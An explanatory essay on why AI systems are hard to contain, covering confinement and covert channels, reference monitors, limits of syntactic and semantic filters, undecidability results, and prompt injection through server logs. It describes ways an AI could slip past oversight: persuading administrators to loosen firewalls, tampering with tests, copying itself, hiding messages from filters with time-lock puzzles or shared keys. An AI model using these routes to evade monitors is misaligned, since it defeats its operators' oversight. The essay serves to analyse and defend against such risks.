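# The semantic attack surface: why AI systems are harder to contain than ordinary software

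## What does software containment guarantee, and what does it assume?

In computer security, containment means limiting what a system can affect or reveal, whatever it tries to do. Engineers have worked on it since at least the early 1970s, first to keep programs on shared computers from accessing one another's data, and later to contain downloaded software and malware samples. They now also use it for AI agents, which are AI models that repeatedly call tools to carry out a task. They usually use sandboxes (isolated environments that limit the files, programs and networks a process can reach), virtual machines and firewalls, all of which work by blocking operations.

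Suppose an agent monitors a company's servers and writes a daily report on them. A firewall rule blocks outgoing traffic on port 22, which administrators use for remote logins. Whenever the agent tries to connect through that port, the firewall drops the packets. But if the agent's report says that the nightly backups fail because port 22 is closed, and that the fix is to open it, an administrator may find this plausible and change the rule. The firewall still works correctly in this case, since it lets the traffic through only after the rule allows it.

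The semantic attack surface is all the points at which a system can cause effects through what its messages mean to whoever reads them. How much of a capable AI system's influence passes through that surface, and what ordinary controls can do about it, depends on what those controls guarantee. They guarantee less than people tend to assume, and their designers were mostly candid about this.

### The confinement problem

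The classic statement of the difficulty is Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs a program that someone else wrote, such as a tax calculator, and gives it confidential data. Lampson calls this program the service. Even if the service accesses only the files it is allowed to, it can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the service's owner. Lampson set aside the bad work and focused on preventing leaks. He defined the confinement problem as running an arbitrary program so that it "cannot transmit information to any other program except its caller".

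The most obvious ways for the service to leak data are to write it into a file in its owner's directory or send it to a program that its owner controls. Other ways are less direct. The owner has to receive a bill, and the amount can encode a few bits about the customer. If the system stops one program from writing a file while another is reading it, the service can also signal a bit by opening a file or leaving it closed. The owner's program then tries to open the same file, and reads success or failure as a zero or a one. With two more files to mark when each bit is ready and when it has arrived, the two programs can pass a stream of data without exchanging messages. The service can also vary how much it computes and how often it uses the disk, while another program measures the resulting changes in the machine's speed.

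Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not designed to carry it. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy applies the idea to AI with the example of a system that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, including the operating system, is clearly sufficient, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. The workable version lets the program call others if the customer trusts them or they are confined in the same way. The customer also specifies in advance everything that goes into the bill and the covert channels, and the operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. A customer who can accept some leakage can instead cap its rate.

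All of this assumes a complete list of channels, and Lampson did not expect any rigorous way of finding every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that a system can close storage and billing channels with little loss of speed, but that closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably.

The definition does not limit what a confined service may send its customer, because the customer asked for an answer. For AI, this omission matters more than what the definition covers. Lampson recognized that the answer might be bad, but judged that this problem had no general technical solution short of certifying the program. He noted that a wrong answer at least leaves the customer with evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no trace. That evidence is useful for a tax calculation, which somebody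 can redo, but less so for a forty-page analysis commissioned because nobody on the staff could do the work.

### The reference monitor and least privilege

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), published a year before Lampson's note, proposed the component that most containment still depends on. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Operating systems of the day ran to more than 100,000 instructions, too many for anyone to check. Much of that code had unrestricted access to memory, so a flaw almost anywhere could let a hostile user take control of the machine.

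Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a small trusted component that checks every access a program makes to data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is authorised to do. It also checks the kind of access, since permission to read a file does not include permission to change it. The monitor must meet three conditions. It must be tamper-proof, because a monitor that a program can alter protects nothing. The system must invoke it for every access, including the operating system's own actions. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test until they are sure it is correct. The American federal catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, keeps all three conditions almost word for word.

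Anderson described the monitor as "a device to provide containment of programs in execution" and denied that it was a model of secure computing. Somebody still has to decide what to authorise, and Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* offered principles for that decision in 1975. Under least privilege, every program and every user gets only the permissions that the job needs, which limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit afterwards. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, access is refused unless it is explicitly permitted. This is the idea behind an allowlist, which is a list of the only destinations or operations permitted. Accidental omissions from an allowlist are easier to discover, because a legitimate user who is refused access soon complains, while an omission from a list of forbidden things may never be noticed.

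Fifty years ago, Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that security is a negative requirement. Nothing unauthorised should happen, and establishing that means anticipating every threat. Concentrating on protection mechanisms, "especially those logically impossible to defeat", can therefore create false confidence in the system as a whole. They added that computers were poor at controlling information once an authorised person had received it. A "Top Secret" stamp stays on a document when it leaves the room and is backed by penalties. Few computer systems had anything comparable, and those that did had it incompletely.

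The same design now surrounds AI agents. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that sits at the boundary of an agent's isolated environment, where every outside effect has to cross a small fixed set of channels for files, network traffic and control. It gives three guarantees, and they hold even if the agent is fully adversarial:

- every effect that leaves the environment passes the monitor;
- no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it;
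- nobody outside ever observes an effect that the monitor refused.

These strong properties rest on stated assumptions, chiefly that the mediated channels are the only channels (Lampson's concern) and that the host machine and the monitor are correct. *Kairos* adds that the guarantees hold regardless of how the monitor decides, so they ensure only that it makes a decision. If the monitor releases the server report because it is a text file of the expected size going to the expected folder, all three guarantees have held, and the administrator still reads that the port ought to be open.

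### What the ordinary tools check

A process sandbox restricts system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. Krzyzanowski (2020) explains in *Application Sandboxing* that without these calls a program can do nothing but compute, so they are a natural place to enforce restrictions. A policy might let a program open only files under the user's home directory whose names end in ".txt", and only for reading. Apple's sandbox matches file names against patterns in this way. Seccomp, a widely used Linux filter, can check which call a program makes and the numbers passed with it, but it cannot follow a pointer to text stored elsewhere in memory, so it cannot check file names. Neither checks what the text inside a file means to a person.

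Virtual machines rely more on isolation and less on inspection. In the simplest version that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, the hardware records where each program's stretch of memory starts and how long it is, and rejects any reference outside it. With similar arrangements for storage and for input and output, the program appears to have a computer to itself. The isolation can be excellent, but it deliberately leaves an opening for output, because a virtual machine is useless if its user can never see any.

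A firewall filters packets by source or destination address, port and protocol, and some firewalls also inspect more of the traffic. The rules for any of these tools can be written as an allowlist. For example, the rules in *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for coding agents, must let the agent reach the language-model services, package registries and documentation servers it needs, while stopping it from sending data to an attacker's machine. That policy can be enforced by destination, but it doesn't restrict what the agent writes in its requests to the permitted destinations.

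None of these tools provides its guarantee perfectly. *Sandlock* excludes flaws in the operating-system kernel and side channels like the cooling fan from its scope, which is normal practice. Krzyzanowski notes that Java's sandbox looked simple to build but produced more than twenty years of bugs. For *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched the public database of software vulnerabilities and found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had had a critical flaw in the preceding two years. A more recent survey, *Agentic AI Security* (2025), still lists sandbox flaws among the open problems. Engineers can in principle find and patch these implementation flaws one at a time, but the administrator's opening of port 22 did not involve a bug.

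### Form and meaning

A syntactic control allows or blocks an operation based on its form, such as its destination, port, file path or format. A semantic effect results from what a message means to a reader. The terms entered computer security from military writing. Libicki's 1995 study *What Is Information Warfare?* defined a semantic attack by contrast with ordinary hacking, which makes systems fail. A system under semantic attack keeps running and appears to work correctly, but gives answers that don't match reality. His example was a nuclear plant that shuts itself down because someone has made its sensors falsely register an earthquake.

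Schneier (2000) took up the distinction and applied it to people. Syntactic attacks exploit the operating logic of computers and networks, while semantic attacks "target the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content". His example was a forged e-mail of August 2000, apparently from the company Emulex, announcing that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its earnings. A press-release service published it without checking, financial news sites passed it on, and the share price fell from $113 to $43 before anyone exposed the hoax. The people who lost most had set up automatic sell orders, so programs as well as people were responding to the hoax.

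Libicki expected digital signatures and human oversight to be in place by the time such attacks became practical. Schneier thought signatures were irrelevant because the vulnerability is the person reading. Schneier's view looks right for a contained AI system, though for a reason neither writer had cause to consider. A signature proves where a message came from, so it might well have stopped the Emulex forgery. But a signature on the agent's server report would verify correctly, because the agent did write the report.

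Software can take meaning into account, but controls differ in how far they do so. A port check ignores content. A mail gateway that blocks anything shaped like a credit-card number examines content, but only for its pattern, and a spam filter weighs words. A language model acting as a monitor can go further, summarising the server report and flagging that it contains a request to change the firewall. Schneier wrote in 2000 that web filters were incredibly stupid at extracting meaning from text meant for humans, but that description does not fit current language models.

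The kind of assurance changes along the scale. A port check gives the same verdict on every packet with the same port number, and an engineer can test it exhaustively. A model's verdict depends on how it interprets the text. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) contrasts software that executes exactly what is written with language models, in which context and inference shape meaning. A monitor that uses a language model is therefore part of the semantic attack surface it is meant to guard. It is exposed to prompt injection, which is text that a model reads as material for its task but follows as an instruction. Filters that check only the form of the text avoid this exposure, but there are formal limits on what they can detect.

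### Malware in a sandbox, AI in a sandbox

Security researchers have long studied suspect programs by running them in a sandbox and recording which files they touch and which network addresses they contact. AI laboratories test new models in a way that looks similar and uses many of the same tools, so one might expect this experience to carry over.

Containing malware for analysis and containing an AI system present some of the same problems. Both are exposed to bugs in the same virtual machines, and some malware already checks whether it is running in an analysis environment and hides its harmful behaviour if it is. But a malware analyst needs only a record of what the specimen did, and can delete everything it produced afterwards. People run an AI system to use its output, which can include advice they follow and code they install. Malware authors also fix most of their programs' tricks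 in advance, while an AI agent can examine the particular sandbox it is in, try something, read the error message and try something else.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets out requirements for containing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks, which was then hypothetical. It defines the containment problem as building a container in which people can run tests safely and reliably, even on a system whose motives and abilities they do not know. The definition includes reliability because the system might corrupt the test results even if it does not escape.

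That makes safety testing circular. A careful team tests a system before relying on it, to find out whether it is safe. But Babcock and colleagues pointed out that if the system is capable enough, the testing may itself be unsafe, since the system may have reason to tamper with the test environment, copy itself to other machines, or talk its developers into something dangerous. Finding out whether the tests are safe to run would require more tests, which may carry the same risk.

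Their longer paper of 2017 spells out what the barriers must prevent. The system must not be able to falsify tests or monitoring so that researchers think it safe, gain access to more resources, plant dormant copies of itself in the firmware of devices, or break into computers on the internet. Only some of this is about the outer wall. An air gap, the physical disconnection of a machine from every network, deals with the internet and does nothing for the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware. Babcock and colleagues divided the work into seven subproblems:

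- modelling the threat;
- trading security against usability;
- choosing concrete mechanisms;
- managing sensitive information;
- human factors;
- tripwires, which are alarms that shut the system down;
- graceful degradation, so that one broken mechanism does not mean a total escape.

Sensitive information includes anything the system could use to manipulate the staff. Under human factors, Babcock and colleagues wanted someone to map every channel through which the system might get a message to untrained personnel. At the time, they considered the human side more encouraging, because Yampolskiy had already proposed ways to restrict a system's communication so that it could not trick an operator (the person who runs, approves or can stop it), whereas essentially no one had worked on stopping an AGI from hacking its way out. But those proposals worked by limiting what the system could say,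 and a system that can say very little is of limited use. Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a temporary measure that would keep testing possible while researchers developed systems that would not need it.

### The argument in four premises

One can now state the case against relying on conventional containment fairly exactly.

1. Syntactic controls enforce rules about operations they can name.
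2. A useful AI must produce content that others act on.
3. The effect of content depends on how its readers interpret it.
4. A goal-directed system can choose content for its effect.

Therefore syntactic controls alone cannot contain a useful, goal-directed AI.

Almost by definition, syntactic controls enforce only the rules someone can write in terms of ports, paths and calls. The claim about usefulness is easier to dispute. "Others" covers programs as well as people, and some outputs leave very little to interpretation. For example, a mechanical checker can verify a mathematical proof, and persuasion plays no part. If enough valuable work took that form, much of the argument would no longer apply. At present, most of what people want from AI systems is code, advice, analysis and messages, which a person or program has to read and act on.

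The Emulex case shows that a text's effects depend on how its recipients interpret it. The same text would have had no effect if the press-release service had telephoned the company to check it.

The remaining premise is only that a system performing goal-directed optimisation, which is a search for the actions or outputs that best achieve a goal, *can* choose its words for their effect. How often and how well real systems do this is an empirical question. The system does not have to want to escape. If developers train a model by rewarding whatever its evaluators (the people, programs or models that score its work) approve of, training favours content that wins approval, some of which may be persuasive without being true.

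The word "alone" in the conclusion matters, because the argument gives no reason to take the firewall down. Without the firewall, the agent in the opening example could have opened the connection itself without persuading anybody, in milliseconds and perhaps without leaving a trace. With the rule in place, it had to go through a person, who may say no, and the process takes time and leaves a written request that someone can question later. The argument also doesn't show that systems have mostly got out by persuasion. An unpatched sandbox is an easier way out than a sceptical administrator, and while such sandboxes are common, ordinary security work will prevent a lot of harm. Least privilege still limits the damage even after the administrator has been persuaded. If the administrator's account can change only the rule for port 22, a persuasive report can lead to only that port being opened.

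## Why can a rule about form not decide what a message means?

Computer scientists have proved several theorems about which rules a program can enforce or check. These theorems help us judge whether a cleverer rule than a port check could catch a server report that misleads the administrator. They bear on two premises of the argument, that syntactic controls enforce rules about operations they can name and that the effect of content depends on its readers. The mathematics is sound, but every result rests on assumptions, and people have often drawn conclusions that those assumptions don't support.

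### What a monitor can enforce by watching

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider of Cornell University worked out what a monitor can achieve just by watching a program run. (He is not the Schneier who wrote about semantic attacks the same year.) He considered every mechanism that observes a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. This class includes reference monitors, firewalls and most operating system protections. Such a mechanism has information only about what the program has done so far, not about what it will do next or what it would have done with different input.

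Schneider defined a security policy very broadly, as any test that a set of possible runs either passes or fails. He then showed that a monitor can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions:

- Each run passes or fails by itself. In symbols, a set of runs S satisfies the policy exactly when p(s) is true for every run s in S, where p is a test on one run. The monitor sees only one run, so its verdict cannot depend on others.
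- If p fails for a finite run, it fails for every continuation of that run. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
- If p fails for a run, it already fails for some finite beginning of that run. Otherwise there would be no moment at which to step in.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which means they require that some definite bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop the program when it next tries to send a message. No monitor can enforce a rule that every customer who pays eventually gets the service, because a customer who hasn't received it yet may still get it later.

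The converse of the theorem does not hold, because a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a printer, since it can stop a program but cannot stop time from passing. Other researchers have since shown that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce somewhat more than those that only halt the program, but these also work from a single run.

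Suppose the agent that writes the daily server report must not cause an unwarranted change to the firewall. The step where its run goes wrong is hard to find, because an honest run on a day when the port should be open consists of the same kinds of steps. Any harm comes the next morning, when the administrator changes the setting, and that change is not part of the run the monitor watches.

An engineer could extend the monitor to the firewall's settings and refuse every change to port 22. The monitor can enforce this rule because a change to the setting is a definite event, but the rule also blocks changes that should happen. Schneider described this trade-off in general terms. A monitor can always enforce a stricter policy than its owner wants, and the strictest policy permits nothing.

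He also showed that several monitors working together enforce the combination of their separate rules, so engineers can build a complex policy out of simple ones. But the combined policy still belongs to the same class. Using a firewall, a path check and a system-call filter together does not produce a judgment about something that none of them observes.

Even a simple rule depends on how its terms are defined. The ban on sending after reading works only if the definition of "send" covers every way the program can send anything, including ways that Schneider described as "buried deep within the bowels of the target". This is another form of Lampson's problem of listing all the channels.

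### Secrecy is a fact about many runs

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined precisely what it means for a system to leak nothing, a property they called noninterference. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other part later sees. Applied to secrets, this means that changing only the secret must not change the visible output.

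Suppose a program reads a secret digit, either 0 or 1, and then prints a digit. In one run the secret is 1 and the program prints 1. Nobody can tell from this run whether the program leaks. It depends on what happens in another run, where the secret is 0:

| | Output when the secret is 1 | Output when the secret is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking program | 1 | 0 |
| Safe program | 1 | 1 |

The leaking program prints the secret, and the safe program always prints 1. When the secret is 1, a monitor records the same events for both programs, a read followed by a printed 1. The leak is a relation between runs, in which the output changes with the secret, so no test applied to one run at a time can express it. By Schneider's first condition, no monitor of his kind can enforce exactly this policy.

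Blocking runs can even create a leak. Suppose the program ignores the secret and prints a random digit, which reveals nothing. If a monitor halts the program whenever the digit differs from the secret, every output that gets through equals the secret, even though the monitor has only removed runs. This can't happen with a safety property, because removing runs never violates one.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) presents a general theory of policies that concern sets of runs, and a way to verify some of them. An engineer can analyse the program's code, or run it twice with different secrets and compare the outputs. The engineer could also compare runs of an AI model, but its output usually varies at random from run to run, so the comparison would have to be statistical, and it would cover only the secrets that somebody thought to vary. A stricter alternative is to ban sending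 after reading, which stops a program from sending out what it has read but also stops harmless messages.

Noninterference is the wrong goal for a useful AI system, though. If nothing the agent did could influence what the administrator sees, the administrator would get no report. The operator wants the report to convince the administrator that the backups have failed if they have. Under noninterference, a true warning and a manipulative one both count as interference. A definition that separated them would have to include truth, relevance and what the reader already believes, which would make it much harder to state exactly.

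### No checker works for every program

One could examine a program beforehand instead of watching it run. Alan Turing proved a basic limit on this approach in 1936 when he showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt or run forever.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of the argument to AI. Suppose a verifier could correctly determine, for any AI model, whether its outputs would be acceptable. An opponent could write a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the verdict is "acceptable", the model produces an unacceptable output, and if the verdict is "unacceptable", it produces only acceptable outputs. The verifier is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

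In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints "yes". For any program, we can write a second one that runs the first with its output switched off and then prints "yes". The second program prints "yes" exactly when the first halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing had shown to be impossible. A similar construction works for any other non-trivial behaviour.

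Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can settle any non-trivial question about what programs do. It does not apply to the text of a program, so a checker can still answer simple questions about form, such as whether the code contains the word "delete" or runs to more than a thousand lines. For programs, the difference between form and meaning can therefore be stated exactly.

In Rice's theorem, "meaning" refers only to what a program does when a machine runs it, so the theorem applies directly when an AI agent's output is code. A paragraph in a report has no such fixed interpreter. Its effect depends on a reader whose beliefs nobody has written down. This makes the effect harder to predict in practice, but Rice's theorem does not cover it.

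### Does this make containment impossible?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the gluing argument to harm. Suppose a function Harm(R, D) could always decide whether running program R on input D would harm people. The paper constructs a program called HaltHarm, which runs a given program T on an input I and then calls a routine that harms people. Running T on I is harmless in itself, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such function exists.

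Extending the argument from harm to containment requires further assumptions. In this argument, a machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise, so switching everything off does not count. The argument also assumes that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than the best human minds, can run any program, takes input as complex as the state of the world, and has at least one harmful operation available. Under these assumptions, no single algorithm solves the containment problem in every case.

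The harm in this proof comes from a named routine, so an ordinary run-time monitor of Schneider's kind could control HaltHarm without predicting anything. It could let the program run and stop it when it was about to call that routine. The theorem limits what anyone can determine in advance. It does not address harm that comes from no operation anyone can name, such as the harm from a misleading report, which is harder for run-time monitors to prevent.

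The Max Planck Society gave the public a stronger claim with the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which leaves out all of the assumptions. The month after the paper appeared, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They accept the theorem, but point out that it concerns a procedure for *arbitrary* programs, while engineers work on particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

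An engineer can use this in two ways. One is to refuse whatever nobody can verify. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always returns a correct "safe" or "unsafe", but it allows one that sometimes returns "don't know". An operator can refuse a program if the checker returns "don't know" or is still running after an hour. Schneider describes a working method of this kind, called proof-carrying code. The supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the policy, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding one is not. With this approach, the operator also turns away many safe programs because nobody has proved them safe.

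The other way is to restrict the class of programs, as Melo and colleagues recommend. A typical neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each output, so it always halts, and in principle one could test it on every possible input. But there are 2^L possible inputs of L bits. A single page of about 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would give 2^24,000 cases, too many for any computer to test. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to run a judge program on each output and substitute a harmless default whenever the judge rejects it. This works for any model that is sure to halt. An agent, which calls a model in a loop until some condition is met, may never halt, so the guarantee fails unless the designer caps the number of steps.

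Strictly speaking, nothing about a real computer is undecidable, because its memory is finite. But Melo and colleagues argue that checking a computer by working through all its possible states takes a much bigger computer, which would also need checking.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to restricted programs. They grant that formal verification works for things like train scheduling, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change has to take in the state of the world and cannot be limited in this way. The CSER researchers reply that even an AI better than people at every task people routinely face would not need to run arbitrary subroutines. They note that a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, yet we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle.

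CSER seems to have the stronger argument. Its proposed restriction is more burdensome than it sounds, because many AI agents now write and run new code as a normal part of their work. But an operator can run that code with a time limit and few permissions, and accept some refusals. CSER also concedes that a program whose consequences are predictable in principle may be far too complex to predict in practice.

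Both ways forward need someone to write down the property to be checked. This is easy enough for trains, where the property is that no two occupy the same stretch of track. Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty of their proposal. For the server report, the judge would have to decide whether the text misleads the administrator, and nobody knows how to express that as a formula. The lack of a specification therefore prevents formal verification of this kind of content long before undecidability becomes an obstacle.

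### Hidden meaning and the reader's knowledge

Language models brought the question back in a practical form, because their providers want to block harmful text as well as harmful programs. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) uses "censorship" for any mechanism outside the model that checks a text and replaces it if it is not permissible. The paper calls censorship semantic if it goes by content, such as a ban on instructions for harmful activities, and syntactic if it goes by form, such as a list of banned words.

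Their first argument applies Rice's theorem to models that read or write code. No filter can decide in every case whether a model has broken a rule against outputting malware. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real models, whose inputs and outputs have a maximum length.

Their second argument does cover texts of limited length, and it is more relevant to meaning. They assume that an impermissible text remains impermissible when reversibly disguised if the recipient knows how to undo the disguise, and that the model can apply any such disguise on request. From this they prove that a semantic filter must permit everything or nothing if it has access only to the output and no information about what the recipient knows.

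To prove this, suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. Take a group of forbidden texts and pair each with a different permitted text. The pairing is a reversible disguise, since anyone who has it can recover the forbidden text from the permitted one. The recipient might have it. By the starting principle, the filter should then have forbidden those permitted texts too, which is a contradiction.

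The theorem holds however much computing power the filter has, because the filter still has no information about what the recipient knows. This is the closest this literature comes to proving the premise that content has its effect through a reader. But the theorem requires the filter to reject a text if *any* possible recipient could recover something harmful from it, a standard so demanding that even a weather forecast is suspect. It does not cover a filter that estimates how likely a hidden meaning is and accepts some risk. As Glukhov and colleagues recognise, it also does not cover a filter that sees the request together with the answer.

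Glukhov and colleagues also study a different setting from containment, in which a malicious user has arranged with the model to disguise messages. The administrator in the server example has no such arrangement and needs none, because the report's argument is in plain English. In both settings, the filter would need facts about the reader and the situation that are not in the text.

Glukhov and colleagues add the problem of composition, in which a user asks for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and combines them into something harmful. Each piece rightly passes inspection because it has innocent uses. They also show that if a filter permits just two different outputs, a user can in the worst case extract forbidden content one bit at a time, provided that nothing blocks the requests. They suggest returning to syntactic rules, in the strictest case a fixed set of approved inputs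 and outputs. This gives guarantees but makes the model much less useful.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

A later result applies even without a secret arrangement between user and model. Companies often guard a large model with a smaller one that screens requests or answers, because a full-sized filter would be slow and expensive. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes how the gap in computing power between filter and model interested cryptographers, including the Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser.

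In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved that for any varied enough source of benign prompts, there exist a model and a method of producing harmful prompts for it such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the benign ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, along with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest and others introduced in 1996, seal a message so that anyone can open it after a set amount of computation, but nobody can open it much sooner, even with many machines working in parallel. In the original version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n, to get r^(2^t) mod n. Whoever made n by multiplying two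 primes knows a shortcut, but everyone else apparently has to do the squarings one after another. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way, so the existence of time-lock puzzles remains an assumption.

The proof relies on the model having enough time to solve such a puzzle when the filter does not. A suitably prepared puzzle looks like random noise until it is solved. Benign prompts also vary at random, so the filter cannot distinguish them from a prompt that contains a puzzle.

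The words "there exist a model" limit the result, because the proof uses an artificial model that looks for a puzzle, opens it and obeys what is inside. Ball and colleagues reply that one counterexample is enough, since an outside filter should work for any model it guards, and that real models can behave similarly. In their small experiments, disguised prompts got past two widely available filters more often than plain ones in almost every case. This is good evidence that the gap matters in practice, but operators still have to find out how large it is for their own model.

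Their theorem about output filters matters more for containment, where the danger lies in what the model writes. Ball and colleagues show that even if the filter may use more computing time than the model, there can be a model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the model's harmful outputs from harmless ones. The measure of harm represents the effects of carrying out the output in the world, which may take far longer to work out than any filter has. They give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. They conclude that the only way to judge harm in the end is to carry out the output. This is too strong as a general statement, because both the model and the measure of harm were made for the proof, and people judge many plans tolerably well by reading them. But it does fit the server report, where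 the harm depends on who is waiting to use port 22.

If the filter has as much computing power as the model, the theorem about prompts no longer applies. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, an earlier version of the same work, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask why, in that case, one shouldn't discard the untrusted model and use the filter instead. They also ask who makes sure that the filter is aligned, meaning that it judges as people would want. They address the first question to Yoshua Bengio and others, who have proposed using an AI without goals of its own as a guardrail for AI agents.

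Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so an operator may trust a filter to check work that the filter could not have done itself. This weakens the objection that a filter able to judge the work could replace the system that does it. The objection still holds where checking is as hard as doing the work. In both cases, it remains an open question whether the filter itself is aligned.

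Equal computing power also doesn't restore the guarantee if the model cooperates with whoever writes the prompts. Ball and colleagues prove that if the two share a secret key, no filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly, no practical filter) can pick out the harmful prompts. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. Under the stronger assumption that public-key encryption exists, the two don't need to share a secret, because the model can publish a key that the filter also sees. Ball and colleagues grant that such cooperation may be uncommon today. It is a natural concern when several copies of one model work together and can write to each other.

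These results concern filters that see only a model's inputs and outputs. Ball and colleagues infer that auditors should have access to a model's internals. Their theorems do not apply to tools that read a model's internal activity while it runs.

### Perfect filters and good ones

According to Quanta Magazine, Greg Gluch sees the result as a resounding no to the question of whether anyone can align language models from outside without understanding how they work inside. That is fair if aligning a model means guaranteeing its behaviour, whatever the model. The theorems rule out perfect general filters, but they do not give an error rate for any actual filter. A filter that fails once in a trillion messages would be consistent with all the theorems.

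Alfonseca and colleagues concede that, in the best case, the error rate could be made arbitrarily small, though not zero. They note that people run billions of programs every day with no formal guarantee that any of them is safe. They doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligent machine, but they say that computability theory cannot settle whether it would.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, takes a much stricter view. He accepts that a simple fixed program, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe, is fully verifiable. For superintelligence, he considers only the worst case and holds that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where human survival is at stake. This position depends on the stakes and does not follow from the theorems. It is reasonable if a single failure would be irreversible and something is likely to find that failure. But a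 filter that catches most misleading reports is well worth having when the worst outcome is one open port on one company's firewall.

A failure can exist without being easy to find, and Glukhov and colleagues admit that attackers may be unable to find or exploit the undecidable cases reliably. An ordinary user who sends a request once will seldom hit a rare gap in a filter. A system that rewords the same request ten thousand times and keeps whichever version gets through is much more likely to hit one, so a filter's miss rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how well it will stop such a system.

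## How can permitted inputs and outputs be an attack?

Some attacks use inputs and outputs that the system has to permit, so they don't need a gap in a filter. The agent that writes the daily server report, for example, has to read the servers' logs. One log records failed logins, including whatever the visitor typed as a user name. Suppose a stranger types a sentence there instead of a name, saying that monitoring software should recommend opening port 22. The login fails, the server records the attempt, and the agent later reads the log. If the agent copies the recommendation into its report, the stranger has gained some influence over the firewall, even though no program has performed a forbidden operation.

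This is prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison named in 2022. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), he compared it to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The comparison helps explain how the attack works but is a poor guide to stopping it.

### How databases solved the problem

A website that looks up customers by name sends its database a command in SQL, the standard language for such queries. A careless programmer builds the command by joining pieces of text: the SQL for "find the customer called", a quotation mark, whatever the visitor typed, and another quotation mark. This works as long as visitors type names. If a visitor types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the database treats the mark as the end of the name and runs the rest as part of the command. The altered command may reveal the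 whole customer table.

Parameterised queries remove the ambiguity. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database parses it, which settles what the command will do. The program sends the name separately. Because the command has already been parsed, the database treats a quotation mark in the name as part of the name. Nobody has to judge whether the visitor is malicious, and the protection covers inputs that nobody anticipated. With support from the processor, an operating system can similarly protect against attacks that smuggle code into memory as data, by marking a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both.

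These syntactic controls work well because their designers decided in advance what counts as code. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser separate code from data, and *Adaptive Evaluation* points out that natural language has no such grammar. If a manual says "Restart the server after the update", that is an instruction to the person installing the update, but only a fact about the manual to someone summarising it. The words are the same, so no parser could determine which reading applies.

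### Inside a model's context

An application gives a language model one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any documents or tool results. The model uses all of it to calculate how likely each possible next token is, adds one, and repeats. Markers in the sequence show who supplied each part, and developers train models to treat each part accordingly. But nothing in the calculation forces the model to treat the text after a "tool result" marker as data rather than instructions, and other features of the text can outweigh the marker. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the source of a text more by its style than by its label.

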